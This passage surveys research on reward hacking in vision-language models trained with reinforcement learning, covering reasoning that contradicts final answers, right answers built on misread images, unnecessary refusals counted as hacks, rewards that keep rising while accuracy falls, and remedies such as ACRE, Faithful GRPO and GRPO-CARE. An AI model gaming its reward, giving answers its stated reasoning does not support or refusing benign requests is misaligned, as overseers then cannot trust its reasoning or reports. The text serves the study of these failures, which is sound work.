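The publicly released models trained with reinforcement learning generally read diagrams better than the models they started from, but the gains were uneven. VL-Rethinker-7B's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 81.7% at identifying points on the same circle but fell from 57.4% to 50.0% at identifying equal lengths, which is chance on these two-option questions.

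Reasoning tended to improve on the same problems as perception. But in Revisual-R1, a model already fine-tuned on written reasoning, most of the improvement was in using the diagram. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 45.8% with diagrams, but only from 62.3% to 63.8% with descriptions in words. Failures to combine perception and reasoning were harder to remove, and made up a growing share of the remaining errors as the two skills improved.

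The models differed in their training data as well as their training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. MathLens sorts wrong answers by cause but doesn't count right answers that rest on a misread image. The short questions could help count these, although a model might read an angle correctly in a short question and still misread it in its full solution.

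Longer training can make perception worse. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM, including the part that processes images, for 400 steps on geometry problems with real images. In two runs, accuracy on new geometry problems rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%.

Another test checked whether the model could find a named point on a plot and read its coordinate. Each item used two versions of a plot with different answers, and the model had to get both right. Its score fell from 45.5% before training to about 41% in both runs. A 7-billion-parameter model improved by 3.5 points on this test after ordinary training on real images, so an answer-only reward doesn't always damage perception.

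### A text-only comparison

Text-only models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter text-only model trained with rewards for correct final answers. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model found the right answer at least once for about 58% of the problems, but it produced a solution that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted as sound for only 26.7%. These figures aren't comparable with ContextRL's 15%, because 1,024 attempts at each problem give the model many more chances to reach the right answer by luck.

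Human annotators sorted 131 flaws in such solutions into six types. In one type, called "Miracle Steps", the right result suddenly appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it. When the researchers asked the model for answers without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for those with other flaws. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model was partly recalling answers from its earlier training. A VLM could similarly recall the answer to a problem with a familiar diagram without reading the diagram.

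### Is a harmless misreading reward hacking?

The response about magnets reached the right answer without relying on its mistake about the poles. Withholding the reward would discourage its sound reasoning along with the mistake. ContextRL's judge rejected this response, so the 15% figure includes an unknown number of harmless errors.

In Mang and colleagues' text-only sample, 15 of the 131 flaws were errors that didn't affect the answer. The share could be higher for images, which contain many details that a model might describe without needing them to answer.

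Including harmless errors in the count can also hide progress. When Mang and colleagues rewarded sound reasoning instead of final answers, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, but harmless errors rose from 67 to 118. They attribute the rise to more detailed solutions, which give the model more chances to make minor mistakes.

These harmless errors arguably shouldn't be called reward hacking. If misreading the poles never affects the answer, the updates for and against the misreading roughly cancel out, so training neither teaches the mistake nor corrects it. The mistake causes harm only when the answer to a later question depends on whether the magnets attract or repel.

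The habit of assuming that C is on the longer arc is different, because it can earn more reward than looking at the diagram. GRPO then makes the habit more common, even though it doesn't help the model read diagrams. This is reward hacking, even on diagrams where C is on the longer arc and every sentence in the solution is true.

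## Does the written reasoning lead to the answer given?

The VLM that assumed a typical circle diagram at least gave the answer its reasoning supported, but trained VLMs often don't. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) shows a model reasoning towards "lamp" and then answering "box", which was correct. An answer check can't detect this kind of reasoning-answer mismatch, in which the written reasoning supports a different answer from the one the model gives.

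### What the outcome reward does to a mismatch

A mismatch can pair sound reasoning with a wrong answer or unsound reasoning with a right one. On the triangle problem, a model might correctly work out 70° but choose the letter for 80°, or it might misread an angle, work out 80°, and choose the letter for 70°. As with the slips in subtraction, GRPO discourages the reasoning in the first case and reinforces it in the second.

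*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports two kinds of mismatch between reasoning and answer in Video-R1-7B, a publicly released VLM trained with GRPO. On MMVU, a test of expert-level video understanding, 18.4% of the model's responses had sound reasoning but a wrong answer, and 2.5% had unsound reasoning but a right answer.

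The model was right 62.9% of the time. About half of its wrong answers followed sound reasoning, but only 4% of its right answers followed unsound reasoning. If it had always given the answer its reasoning supported, it would have scored about 79%. No remedy for mismatch has produced a gain close to those 16 points, so some of the reasoning counted as sound may not have been. If the count is accurate, most mismatches lowered the model's reward, and only the 2.5% of all answers that were right despite unsound reasoning were false positives.

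### Mismatches become more common during training

Huang and colleagues also compared, before and after GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter VLM that had already been trained on written solutions. A judge model classified the reasoning and answer as consistent in 85.2% of responses on MathVista before GRPO and 81.3% after it. On MMVU, consistency fell from 82.3% to 79.7%. Human experts checked 50 responses per benchmark and also found declines, but of only three responses on MathVista and two on MMVU.

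Kancheti and colleagues found a much larger change. They gave a 7-billion-parameter VLM a cold start and then trained it on about 49,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly about spatial relations, with equal weights for accuracy and format. Over 1,000 steps of plain GRPO, average accuracy on seven spatial benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, while the share of responses with a mismatch rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. This share was highest on the two benchmarks where the model was least accurate, at 57.1% on MindCube and 44.0% on OmniSpatial.

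The paper's results and conclusion both give 26.1% as the rate that its new method reduces to 1.7%, but the abstract gives 24.5%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The abstract's figure may be a mix-up with the size of the reduction, which is 24.4 percentage points, or it may come from an earlier draft. Both figures describe the model after plain GRPO, since the rate before reinforcement learning was 7.4%.

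These rates include wrong answers, so they don't show how much undeserved reward the mismatches earned. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, separated the two. They trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM with GRPO and tested it on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks of visual mathematics and general reasoning:

| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 49.0% | 53.6% |
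| Right answers that contradict or don't follow from the reasoning | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Right answers with consistent reasoning | 47.3% | 47.4% |

Right answers that the reasoning didn't support therefore rose by nearly as much as accuracy did. Accuracy with consistent reasoning reached about 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps, then fell, while ordinary accuracy kept its gains. A developer who watched only accuracy would have had no reason to stop training early.

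Removing the answer options doesn't prevent mismatches between the written reasoning and the final answer. The overall mismatch rate rose from 5.9% to 20.4% on multiple-choice questions and from 1.8% to 14.7% on open ones. On open questions, the model typically derived one result and then put a different number in the answer box without deriving it.

### Why contradicting the reasoning can pay

A VLM can often answer a question about a picture without reasoning in writing. If the answers it would give that way are more accurate than the ones its written reasoning leads to, it gets more reward by giving them. The reward doesn't require the written reasoning to match the answer.

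Results in *Faithful GRPO* suggest that much of the improvement from plain GRPO could have come from the model learning to disregard poor reasoning, although the experiment doesn't test this. Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% when it answered directly and 59.7% when it reasoned first. Its score with reasoning fell to 57.7% after the cold start, and plain GRPO then raised it to 65.1%, about a point above the original model's direct answers.

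Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, provide more direct evidence that answers can be independent of the reasoning. They tested five VLMs trained with reinforcement learning, starting each response with a misleading line of reasoning for the model to continue. Some models still chose the right option while their reasoning argued for a wrong one, so the mismatch helped them avoid a mistake. The models whose accuracy fell least also had the most mismatches, even on ordinary questions.

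The researchers also replaced the reasoning with an uninformative sentence. This changed accuracy by less than two points in most comparisons, and one model's score on CV-Bench rose from 82.3% to 83.8%. Proprietary models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had far fewer mismatches between reasoning and answer, so models can be accurate on these tasks without frequent mismatches.

The type of training question also seems to matter. Jia and colleagues trained the same VLM on text-only arithmetic problems, which are hard to answer at a glance. Its mismatch rate on the image benchmarks fell from 5.0% to 3.4%, while it rose to 8.2% in a comparison run on image questions. Accuracy was similar, at 52.0% after text-only training and 52.9% after image training. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two data sets differ in other ways and the 8.2% is well below the 19% in the main experiment.

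The penalty for drifting from a reference model may also cause the mismatch between reasoning and answer. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, argue that this penalty falls mainly on the reasoning, which is much longer than the answer. It would then keep the reasoning close to its original form while the answer changes to earn more reward. In their video experiments, removing the penalty raised the share of responses with consistent reasoning from 57.9% to 70.0%, without any reward for consistency.

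### Shuffling the options and asking again

Huang and colleagues' method, ACRE (Answer-Consistent Reinforcement Learning), tests whether the reasoning determines the answer. After the model answers a multiple-choice question, the method shuffles the options, gives the model its original reasoning and asks for a second answer. For example, if the reasoning leads to "box", the model should choose "box" again wherever it now appears.

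As a test of existing models, this produced a different picture from the judge. The table shows how often the two answers agreed:

| Model | TempCompass | MMVU | VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cold start | 5.9% | 31.4% | 12.5% |
| After plain GRPO | 10.4% | 49.8% | 25.6% |
| After ACRE | 17.3% | 74.6% | 29.6% |

GRPO improved on the cold-start model on all three video benchmarks, although the judge had rated its reasoning and answers as less consistent with each other. This is likely because the test result also depends on whether the reasoning refers to the answer by its letter. Huang and colleagues observe that reasoning learned from written solutions often ends with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)". After the options are shuffled, C labels a different option, so a model that follows its reasoning and picks C gives a different answer and fails the test.

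The very low scores support this explanation. A model that chose among four options at random would agree with its first answer 25% of the time, so a score of 5.9% suggests that something systematically led the tested model to a different option. The improvement after GRPO may therefore mean only that fewer responses named a letter, or that the model learned to ignore the letter. Replacing each letter in the reasoning with the text of its option before asking again would remove this distortion.

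ACRE turns the same test into a reward. With the weights that worked best, and leaving aside the rewards for format and length, a rollout earns:

| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Accuracy reward | Consistency reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong option | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
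| Wrong | Different wrong option | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A right answer loses only 0.1 if it fails the test. The rule affects wrong answers much more. A wrong answer gets 0.9 if the same reasoning leads to the right option on the second attempt. This gives partial credit for sound reasoning with a wrong answer, which is the more common kind of mismatch in Video-R1-7B. Consistently wrong answers get 0.3, which worked better in the researchers' tests than 0 or 0.5.

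Compared with plain GRPO on the same 9,200 questions, ACRE raised average accuracy from 61.5% to 63.7% on three video benchmarks and from 58.3% to 59.8% on two mathematics benchmarks. Judged consistency rose from 81.3% to 87.5% on MathVista and from 79.7% to 82.8% on MMVU. The second attempt generates only an answer, so it added just 24% to training time in a smaller run.

Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose by 4.8 points, compared with 0.3 on VideoMME and 1.5 on TempCompass. The researchers also used MMVU to choose the reward weights, so that gain is somewhat larger than it would be on a fresh test. Still, every setting they tried beat plain GRPO's 60.8% on MMVU, with scores from 62.9% to 65.6%.

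ACRE's second answer is a small sample of what a piece of reasoning leads to. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger sample, with several answers generated after each piece of reasoning and nothing shuffled. The reasoning gets an advantage based on the average reward of its answers, and each answer gets its own advantage. If a sound argument leads to the right answer three times out of four, it scores 0.75, whereas with a single answer it would have a 25% chance of scoring zero. Averaging therefore protects good reasoning from an occasional wrong answer. But bad reasoning still gets full credit if the model reliably contradicts it and gives the right answer.

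### Consistency as a requirement

Kancheti and colleagues treat consistency as a requirement to meet while maximising the ordinary reward for accuracy and format. Their method, Faithful GRPO, uses three further scores:

- **Consistency (C):** a judge model reads the reasoning and the answer, without the image, and gives 1 if the answer follows and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Semantic grounding (S):** a VLM judge checks each sentence that makes a claim about the image, and the score is the share of these claims that are correct.
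- **Spatial grounding (G):** the boxes that the model draws in its reasoning are compared with annotated boxes, on the questions that have them.

The objective is to maximise the average task reward subject to

average C ≥ 0.95, average S ≥ 0.95, average G ≥ 0.70

GRPO has no direct way to enforce such limits, so the method gives each score an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. The advantage of a rollout becomes

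A = A_task + λ_C A_C + λ_S A_S + λ_G A_G

Each multiplier λ starts at 1. After every batch, the method changes it by 0.05 times the shortfall, keeping it between 0 and 5:

new λ = old λ + 0.05 × (required average − actual average)

If 85% of the eligible rollouts in a batch are consistent, the shortfall is 0.10 and λ_C rises by 0.005. If 99% are consistent, λ_C falls by 0.002. The pressure to be consistent therefore builds gradually while the model misses the requirement and eases once the model meets it.

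The method normalises each score within the group before adding the scores. Suppose three of five rollouts are right, so accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.49, while the spatial scores differ by only about 0.05. In a simple sum, the spatial score would have little effect compared with accuracy. After separate normalisation, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the multipliers determine their relative weight. The drawback is that tiny differences in a noisy score can count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

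The benefit of separate normalisation is that it keeps scores with different spreads comparable. Kancheti and colleagues also argue that it makes a score useful even when the score is the same for every rollout in a group, but subtracting the group's mean still reduces that score to zero.

The consistency and semantic checks apply only to right answers. Otherwise, a model could pass both by describing the image accurately and drawing a coherent but wrong conclusion, which is often easier than getting the answer right. The checks therefore never directly correct a mismatch between the reasoning and a wrong answer. Even so, mismatches became rare across all responses, so the checks seem to have made wrong answers more consistent with their reasoning too.

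The researchers compared several ways of using the scores with the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Accuracy | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and spatial scores added to the reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Accuracy multiplied by consistency, format by spatial score | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Consistency requirement only | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| All three scores with fixed multipliers | 66.3% | 1.1% |
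| All three scores with adjustable multipliers | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Simply adding the scores removed most of the mismatches with almost no loss of accuracy. Multiplying them did worse on both measures, perhaps because a right answer with a mismatch loses all its credit for accuracy, leaving fewer rollouts from which the model can learn to answer correctly. Neither version used the semantic score, so the comparison with the full method is imperfect. Adjusting the multipliers instead of fixing them raised accuracy by less than a point and left slightly more mismatches. Without repeated runs, this is weak evidence for the most complicated part of the method.

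The two-point gain over plain GRPO was uneven. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points on MindCube and 3.9 on OmniSpatial, the benchmarks with the most mismatches, but fell slightly on the two smallest benchmarks. This fits the researchers' view that consistent reasoning helps the model answer hard questions. A 3-billion-parameter model gained about one point on average.

The mismatch rates depend on a judge model. Kancheti and colleagues evaluated with GPT-5.4, a different model from the one that supplied the training rewards, so the improvement also appears under a judge that the model wasn't trained against. But the validation they report, in which two models agreed almost perfectly, covers judgments of whether answers matched the reference, not whether the reasoning was consistent with the answer.

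### Rewarding reasoning that makes the answer likely

Chen and colleagues propose GRPO-CARE, which uses a reference copy of the VLM in training instead of a separate judge. The copy's weights slowly follow those of the model being trained. For each right answer, the copy calculates how probable that answer is given the question, the video and the reasoning. Reasoning that points clearly to "turn off the faucet" should make that answer more probable than reasoning about something else.

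The method compares these probabilities among the right answers to the same question, and gives a bonus of 0.5 to each answer whose probability is at or above the average, with a margin of 0.01. It caps the probability at 0.95, so the model gains nothing from making the reference copy even more certain. Wrong answers get no bonus, for the same reason as in Faithful GRPO.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM to choose the next action in first-person videos of everyday tasks. They tested it on familiar settings and on two levels of less familiar ones, and used GPT-4.1 to judge consistency. These are the results on the hardest level, which included new environments and new kinds of task, with the consistency rate for each method:

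| Training | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the drift penalty | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Bonus if the reference copy reaches the right answer from the reasoning | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 53.4% | 82.4% |

GRPO-CARE also removes the drift penalty, and this change alone accounts for about half of its gain in consistency and two thirds of its gain in accuracy. The bonus accounts for the remaining 12.4 points of consistency and 2.1 points of accuracy. The most consistent version was less accurate than GRPO without a bonus. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of having the reference copy generate an answer.

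Consistency and accuracy can also improve separately. For each question, Jia and colleagues had a judge model rank the rollouts that reached the right answer by the quality of their reasoning, then moved reward from the worst to the best. On open questions, the mismatch rate was 2.7%, compared with 14.7% for plain GRPO, but accuracy was 44.7% with both methods. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy was also about three points higher. Better agreement between reasoning and answer is useful to someone reading the response, even when accuracy doesn't improve.

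### What a consistent story can hide

The rollout that misread the triangle's 50° angle but still answered 70 might also pass a consistency check. The judge in Faithful GRPO is explicitly told to ignore whether the reasoning describes the image accurately, which is why the method needs its grounding scores.

False claims about the image and mismatches between reasoning and answer can occur separately. TreeVGR, another VLM trained for spatial reasoning, made accurate claims about the image 81.9% of the time, but 26.0% of its responses had a mismatch. Faithful GRPO raised the share of accurate claims from 72.7% to 86.0%, with the largest gain on MindCube, from 37.3% to 60.1%. Mismatches had almost disappeared by then, but about one visual claim in seven was still wrong, and about two in five on MindCube.

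A model's reasoning can be accurate and consistent with its answer without having produced that answer. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with VLMs that judged whether an image was persuasive, by editing the visual evidence the model had cited and measuring how much its decision changed. Supervised fine-tuning on written explanations made the models' explanations more accurate and more consistent with their decisions, but it made the decisions less sensitive to the cited evidence. A reward model that receives only text can't distinguish real reasoning from a justification written to fit the answer (*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, 2026).

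A model could pass all these checks by stating its answer at the end of the reasoning, regardless of the earlier steps. "So the object is the box" would lead to "box" after shuffling, make a reference copy assign "box" a high probability, and agree with the final answer when a judge compares them. Faithful GRPO instructs the judge to treat vague reasoning as uncertain but allows it to answer only yes or no. Using a different judge for evaluation wouldn't expose this exploit if both judges accept such statements.

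Judges can also penalise good reasoning. Jia and colleagues inspected their judge's mistakes and found that it sometimes reported a mismatch when a model corrected an earlier answer. It also had trouble when the options appeared only in the image, because it could not determine what the letter stood for. Training against such a judge could teach a model not to correct itself. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of driving models, found signs that a judge's weaknesses carry over to the model trained against it. The trained model did worse than a rival on the kinds of consistency that its judge had most trouble assessing.

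Zhao and colleagues found that a consistency reward produced a new shortcut. They trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM on spatial and counting questions, 40% of which came with a caption or an opening line of reasoning. Half of these additions were correct and half were misleading, so that the model would have to check them against the image. When a rollout earned credit only for a right answer with consistent reasoning, the model's reasoning agreed with its answers. But the model collapsed into following the correct captions and opening lines, since repeating them gives a right answer and a consistent explanation without looking at the image.

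## How can one tell learning from hacking while reward rises?

A model that copies correct captions can earn as much reward as one that reads the images, so its training curve can look just as good. Falling test accuracy is a more visible warning sign. When Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM with GRPO in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the reward kept rising after accuracy on test questions had started to fall, and they call such rewards deceptive.

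### Rising reward, falling accuracy

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mathematics, chart and science questions, with a reward that weighted accuracy at 0.9 and format at 0.1. The reward rose steadily, while accuracy on the benchmarks MathVerse and We-Math rose, levelled off and then fell. On We-Math this happened with both 5,000 and 10,000 training questions. They plot these declines without giving exact values.

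Training for two passes over the full set of about 30,000 questions still helped. These are average accuracies on four benchmarks of visual mathematics:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Cold start only | Cold start, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 31.4% | 33.0% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 47.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 54.2% | 53.6% | 55.2% |

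Yu and colleagues report that a cold start also reduced the late decline. Models with a cold start finished training with lower reward than those without one but had similar or higher test accuracy, so a developer could not have used final reward to pick the more accurate model.

The strongest model benefited least, by one percentage point. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, a cold start added 7.0 points for the weakest model and nothing for the strongest.

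It's unclear how much of this is protection against hacking. The cold start used about 50,000 solutions written by VLMs of the same size or larger, and for the three weaker models it raised accuracy more than GRPO did. These models may have just learned more mathematics from the solutions.

A cold start also carries risks. Chung and colleagues found that, of the kinds of training they compared, only fine-tuning on solutions to image questions didn't improve perception. This fine-tuning also made models less consistent when the researchers altered a diagram, whereas reinforcement learning made them more consistent.

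Fine-tuning can teach a model to hack. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed this with text-only models, in a setting where the researchers could check separately whether a solution passed the tests and whether its mathematics was right. When just 1% of the fine-tuning examples hacked the tests, the models learned to hack, and the behavior resurfaced during reinforcement learning.

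### Hacking, overfitting or forgetting?

Yu and colleagues describe the falling accuracy as both overfitting and reward hacking. Overfitting seems the simpler explanation, because the model would have had many chances to memorise answers. Their listed settings for runs with limited data are 200 steps of 512 questions, or 102,400 questions in all. With 5,000 different questions, the model would train on each one about 20 times and, at ten rollouts each time, attempt it about 200 times.

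The make-up of the reward supports the same conclusion. Format accounts for only a tenth of it, so a long rise must come mostly from answers that the verifier accepts. The model was therefore getting more of the training questions right and fewer of the test questions. Guessing among options would not explain this gap, because it would work about as well on both sets. GRPO also kept improving as the researchers increased the data from 10,000 to 20,000 questions, which would be expected if repetition was the problem.

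Hacking remains possible because the training questions could contain a pattern that the benchmarks lack, such as a favoured option letter. The model could also have learned to exploit the training verifier, since a different judge model graded the benchmarks.

A third possibility is that the model gets better at the training task and forgets something else. Ye and colleagues saw this after training a 7-billion-parameter VLM only on their plots of labelled points. Its accuracy on new plots rose from 42.5% to 74.0% in 30 steps, so it had learned the task. But its accuracy on a set of ordinary image questions fell from 50.9% to 41.9%. Nearly all of the loss was on multiple-choice questions, which the training didn't include.

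To separate these explanations, a developer needs new questions from the same source as the training data. The training verifier grades the answers to them, and so does an oracle judge that also checks the reasoning and the reading of the image:

| Explanation | Reward on training questions | Reward on new questions from the same source | Oracle judge's score on the new questions | Accuracy on other kinds of question |
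|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Rises | Rises | Rises | Often rises |
| Overfitting | Rises | Levels off or falls | Levels off or falls | Often falls |
| Hacking | Rises | Rises | Levels off or falls | Depends on the exploit |
| Forgetting | Rises | Rises | Rises | Falls |

Real runs can combine overfitting, hacking and forgetting. Yu and colleagues measured training reward and benchmark accuracy, which can't distinguish between the three. Their result is good evidence that rising reward can be misleading, but weaker evidence that the model was hacking.

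Researchers working on text-only models have produced clearer cases by deliberately building the flaw into the judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training judge favoured certain words or self-praise, and a judge without these biases provided the comparison. When hacking began, the training reward kept rising while the unbiased judge's score fell or levelled off.

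Hacking began at very different steps in different runs. In two settings it never appeared, possibly because the model produced the favoured behaviour too rarely for the reward to reinforce it. The absence of hacking at step 100 is therefore weak evidence that it will be absent at step 500.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a late collapse in accuracy in another text-only model, which earned reward when an evaluator model answered "yes" to questions about its solutions. The researchers deliberately continued training long after accuracy levelled off, and it then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the right answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Stopping early would also have avoided it, but the evaluator would have remained just as easy to fool.

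### A test built around refusals

Yao and colleagues ran the broadest set of reward-hacking experiments on VLMs. They used Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Most of their questions were about safety and came from existing safety benchmarks. Each of these gives the model an image and a request, which it should answer if benign and refuse if risky. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on 2,439 written responses, then used 649 clearly benign or risky requests for reinforcement learning and 320 for testing. A second version added ambiguous requests to both the reinforcement learning and test sets.

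They compared three rewards. The one they call "outcome-only", or R1, uses a label for the request's risk and looks for phrases such as "I cannot" in the response:

| Request | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

An outcome reward in RLVR usually compares the response with a reference answer, as the verifier for the triangle problem does when it checks whether the model answered 70. R1 checks only whether the model gave an answer, so it isn't an outcome reward in this sense.

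R1 also deducts 0.01 per word, a small penalty that may have a large effect. Suppose all eight rollouts answer a benign request, seven in 100 words and one in ten. The short one scores 1.5 and the others score 0.6 each, including a small bonus that R1 gives to any response of more than five words. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the short answer gets an advantage of +2.65, even if it says nothing useful.

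R2 gives less weight to refusing or answering and adds up to 3 points for using words from a reference response:

keyword reward = 3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear in the response)

This makes empty responses less rewarding, but it still doesn't check meaning. If the reference is "The dog is on the sofa", the response "The dog is not on the sofa" gets all 3 points.

R3 is R2 plus a reward for evidence from the image. For the safety questions, a larger model first listed the objects, people and actions in each image, with about 19 entries on average. R3 rewards mentioning these entries and penalizes content words that are in neither the list nor the reference. A response can therefore earn the evidence reward by naming a knife and a table, even if it gets their positions wrong. It can also lose reward for a correct description that uses words missing from both the list and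 the reference.

### Counting hacks before and after training

A 235-billion-parameter VLM served as the oracle judge. It received the image, the request, the risk label and a reference response, and decided whether the model's response was a hack. Under its instructions, generic or irrelevant answers, unnecessary refusals and overly cautious responses count as hacks. The hacking rate is the share of responses it flagged.

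Under this definition, a response can count as a hack without earning reward. For example, refusing a benign request loses 1.5 points under R1, but the judge would still flag the refusal. Yao and colleagues therefore also calculate the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the hacking rate among requests on which the model earns more reward than it did before reinforcement learning.

Here is an invented example with 200 requests:

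| Requests | Number | Flagged as hacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 60 | 30% (hacking rate) |
| Reward higher than before | 80 | 36 | 45% (newly rewarded failure rate) |
| Reward the same or lower | 120 | 24 | 20% |

On clear requests, Yao and colleagues found that hacks were concentrated where the reward increased. This held with both R1 and R2, in models with 2 and 32 billion parameters.

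The pattern doesn't prove that training created the failures. If 30 of the 36 flagged responses replaced responses that were already hacks, training would have created only six new failures among these requests, but the newly rewarded failure rate would still be 45%. A more direct measure is the number of requests with an acceptable response before training and a hack afterwards.

A separate comparison provides better evidence. The judge scored the old and new responses to each request from 0 to 10. After R1 training on clear requests, the 2-billion-parameter model's average score fell by 0.98 while its reward rose, so by the judge's scores, training had made the responses worse.

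### Larger models and better rewards

These are the hacking rates on clear requests:

| Model size | R1: refuse or answer | R2: adds reference words | R3: adds listed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, but most of the reduction under R1 had occurred by 8 billion parameters. Under R1, the 32-billion-parameter model's average score fell by 0.64, and it did worse than before on 54.9% of requests. The judge flagged only 18.3% of its responses as hacks, so many responses must have become worse without being flagged. R1's preference for short responses could be one reason.

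R2 raised the average score at every model size, though by only 0.01 at 8 billion parameters. At 32 billion, the average rose even though responses to 26.4% of requests got worse.

Adding ambiguous requests raised the hacking rate under R1 to 48.1% for the smallest model, the highest rate with any of these three rewards. On these requests, R1 gives a higher reward for refusing than for answering, while the reference response is an answer with a short safety note. The reward and the judge therefore have conflicting criteria by design. The 48.1% shows what can happen when a reward favours the wrong behaviour, but it doesn't estimate how often models hack when they are rewarded for matching the answer to a geometry problem.

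R3 produced more hacks than R2 at all four sizes. Each difference is only 7 to 11 responses out of 320, so no single comparison is convincing, but the consistent direction suggests that the keyword check wasn't helping.

Yao and colleagues tried another version of R3 on chart questions, in which a VLM judged whether the response's claims matched the image. The hacking rate was 8.5%, compared with 10.0% under R2. They conclude that evidence rewards help when the check is reliable and do harm otherwise.

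That is plausible, but the comparison changes both the task, from safety to charts, and the check. The same 235-billion-parameter VLM provides the chart reward and serves as the oracle judge, so responses could have improved partly by matching what that model scores highly. A fairer test would run both checks on the same questions and use a different judge for evaluation.

All the trained models belong to one family, and the hacking rates come from a judge model rather than large-scale human checks. The ranking of R1 and R2 is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

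### Does the training algorithm matter?

Yao and colleagues compared algorithms using a reward that almost forces a model to hack. It gives +5 for one exact refusal sentence, +1 for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for anything else, with a penalty for long responses. The reward does not depend on the image or the request.

| Algorithm | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
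| GRPO | 48–53% across sizes | 48–53% across sizes | 48–53% across sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across sizes | 67–68% across sizes | 67–68% across sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one rollout in a group of eight earns +5 and the rest earn −1, its advantage under RLOO is 5 − (−1) = 6. Under GRPO it is 2.65, the same as if that rollout had earned 1 and the rest 0. This fits the researchers' explanation that GRPO weakens the effect of an extreme reward.

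They recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But GRPO was also the slowest of the three to reach a high reward with the 2-billion-parameter model, so the model may have had less time to learn to hack. GRPO may also be slow to learn from a good reward. Comparing the algorithms at the same level of reward, instead of after the same amount of training, would show whether GRPO protects against hacking.

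The DAPO result may not apply to the full method. The listed settings change its loss formula but keep a single clipping range of 0.2. Yu and colleagues used different upper and lower clipping limits and removed the penalty for drifting from a reference model.

### When only the format improves

Yao and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on chart questions, rewarding only the format of its answers. Its reward rose to 4.7 times the initial level, while its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. This is an extreme case, because the reward did not depend on whether an answer was right. The gap also depends on how well the model followed the format at the start, since a model that already did so could not have increased its reward nearly as much.

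Even a reward that includes accuracy can rise for the wrong reason. Ye and colleagues gave equal weight to accuracy and format in their experiments with plots. These results are from one set of runs with the 7-billion-parameter VLM, showing the change in reward from step 1 to step 30:

| Input in training | Format reward | Accuracy reward | Total reward | Accuracy on new, more crowded plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
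| Image | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 0.97 | 0.60 to 0.99 | 76.0% |
| Image and helpful caption | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.54 to 0.98 | 0.71 to 0.99 | 55.0% |
| Plain gray canvas | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.44 to 0.52 | 41.5% |

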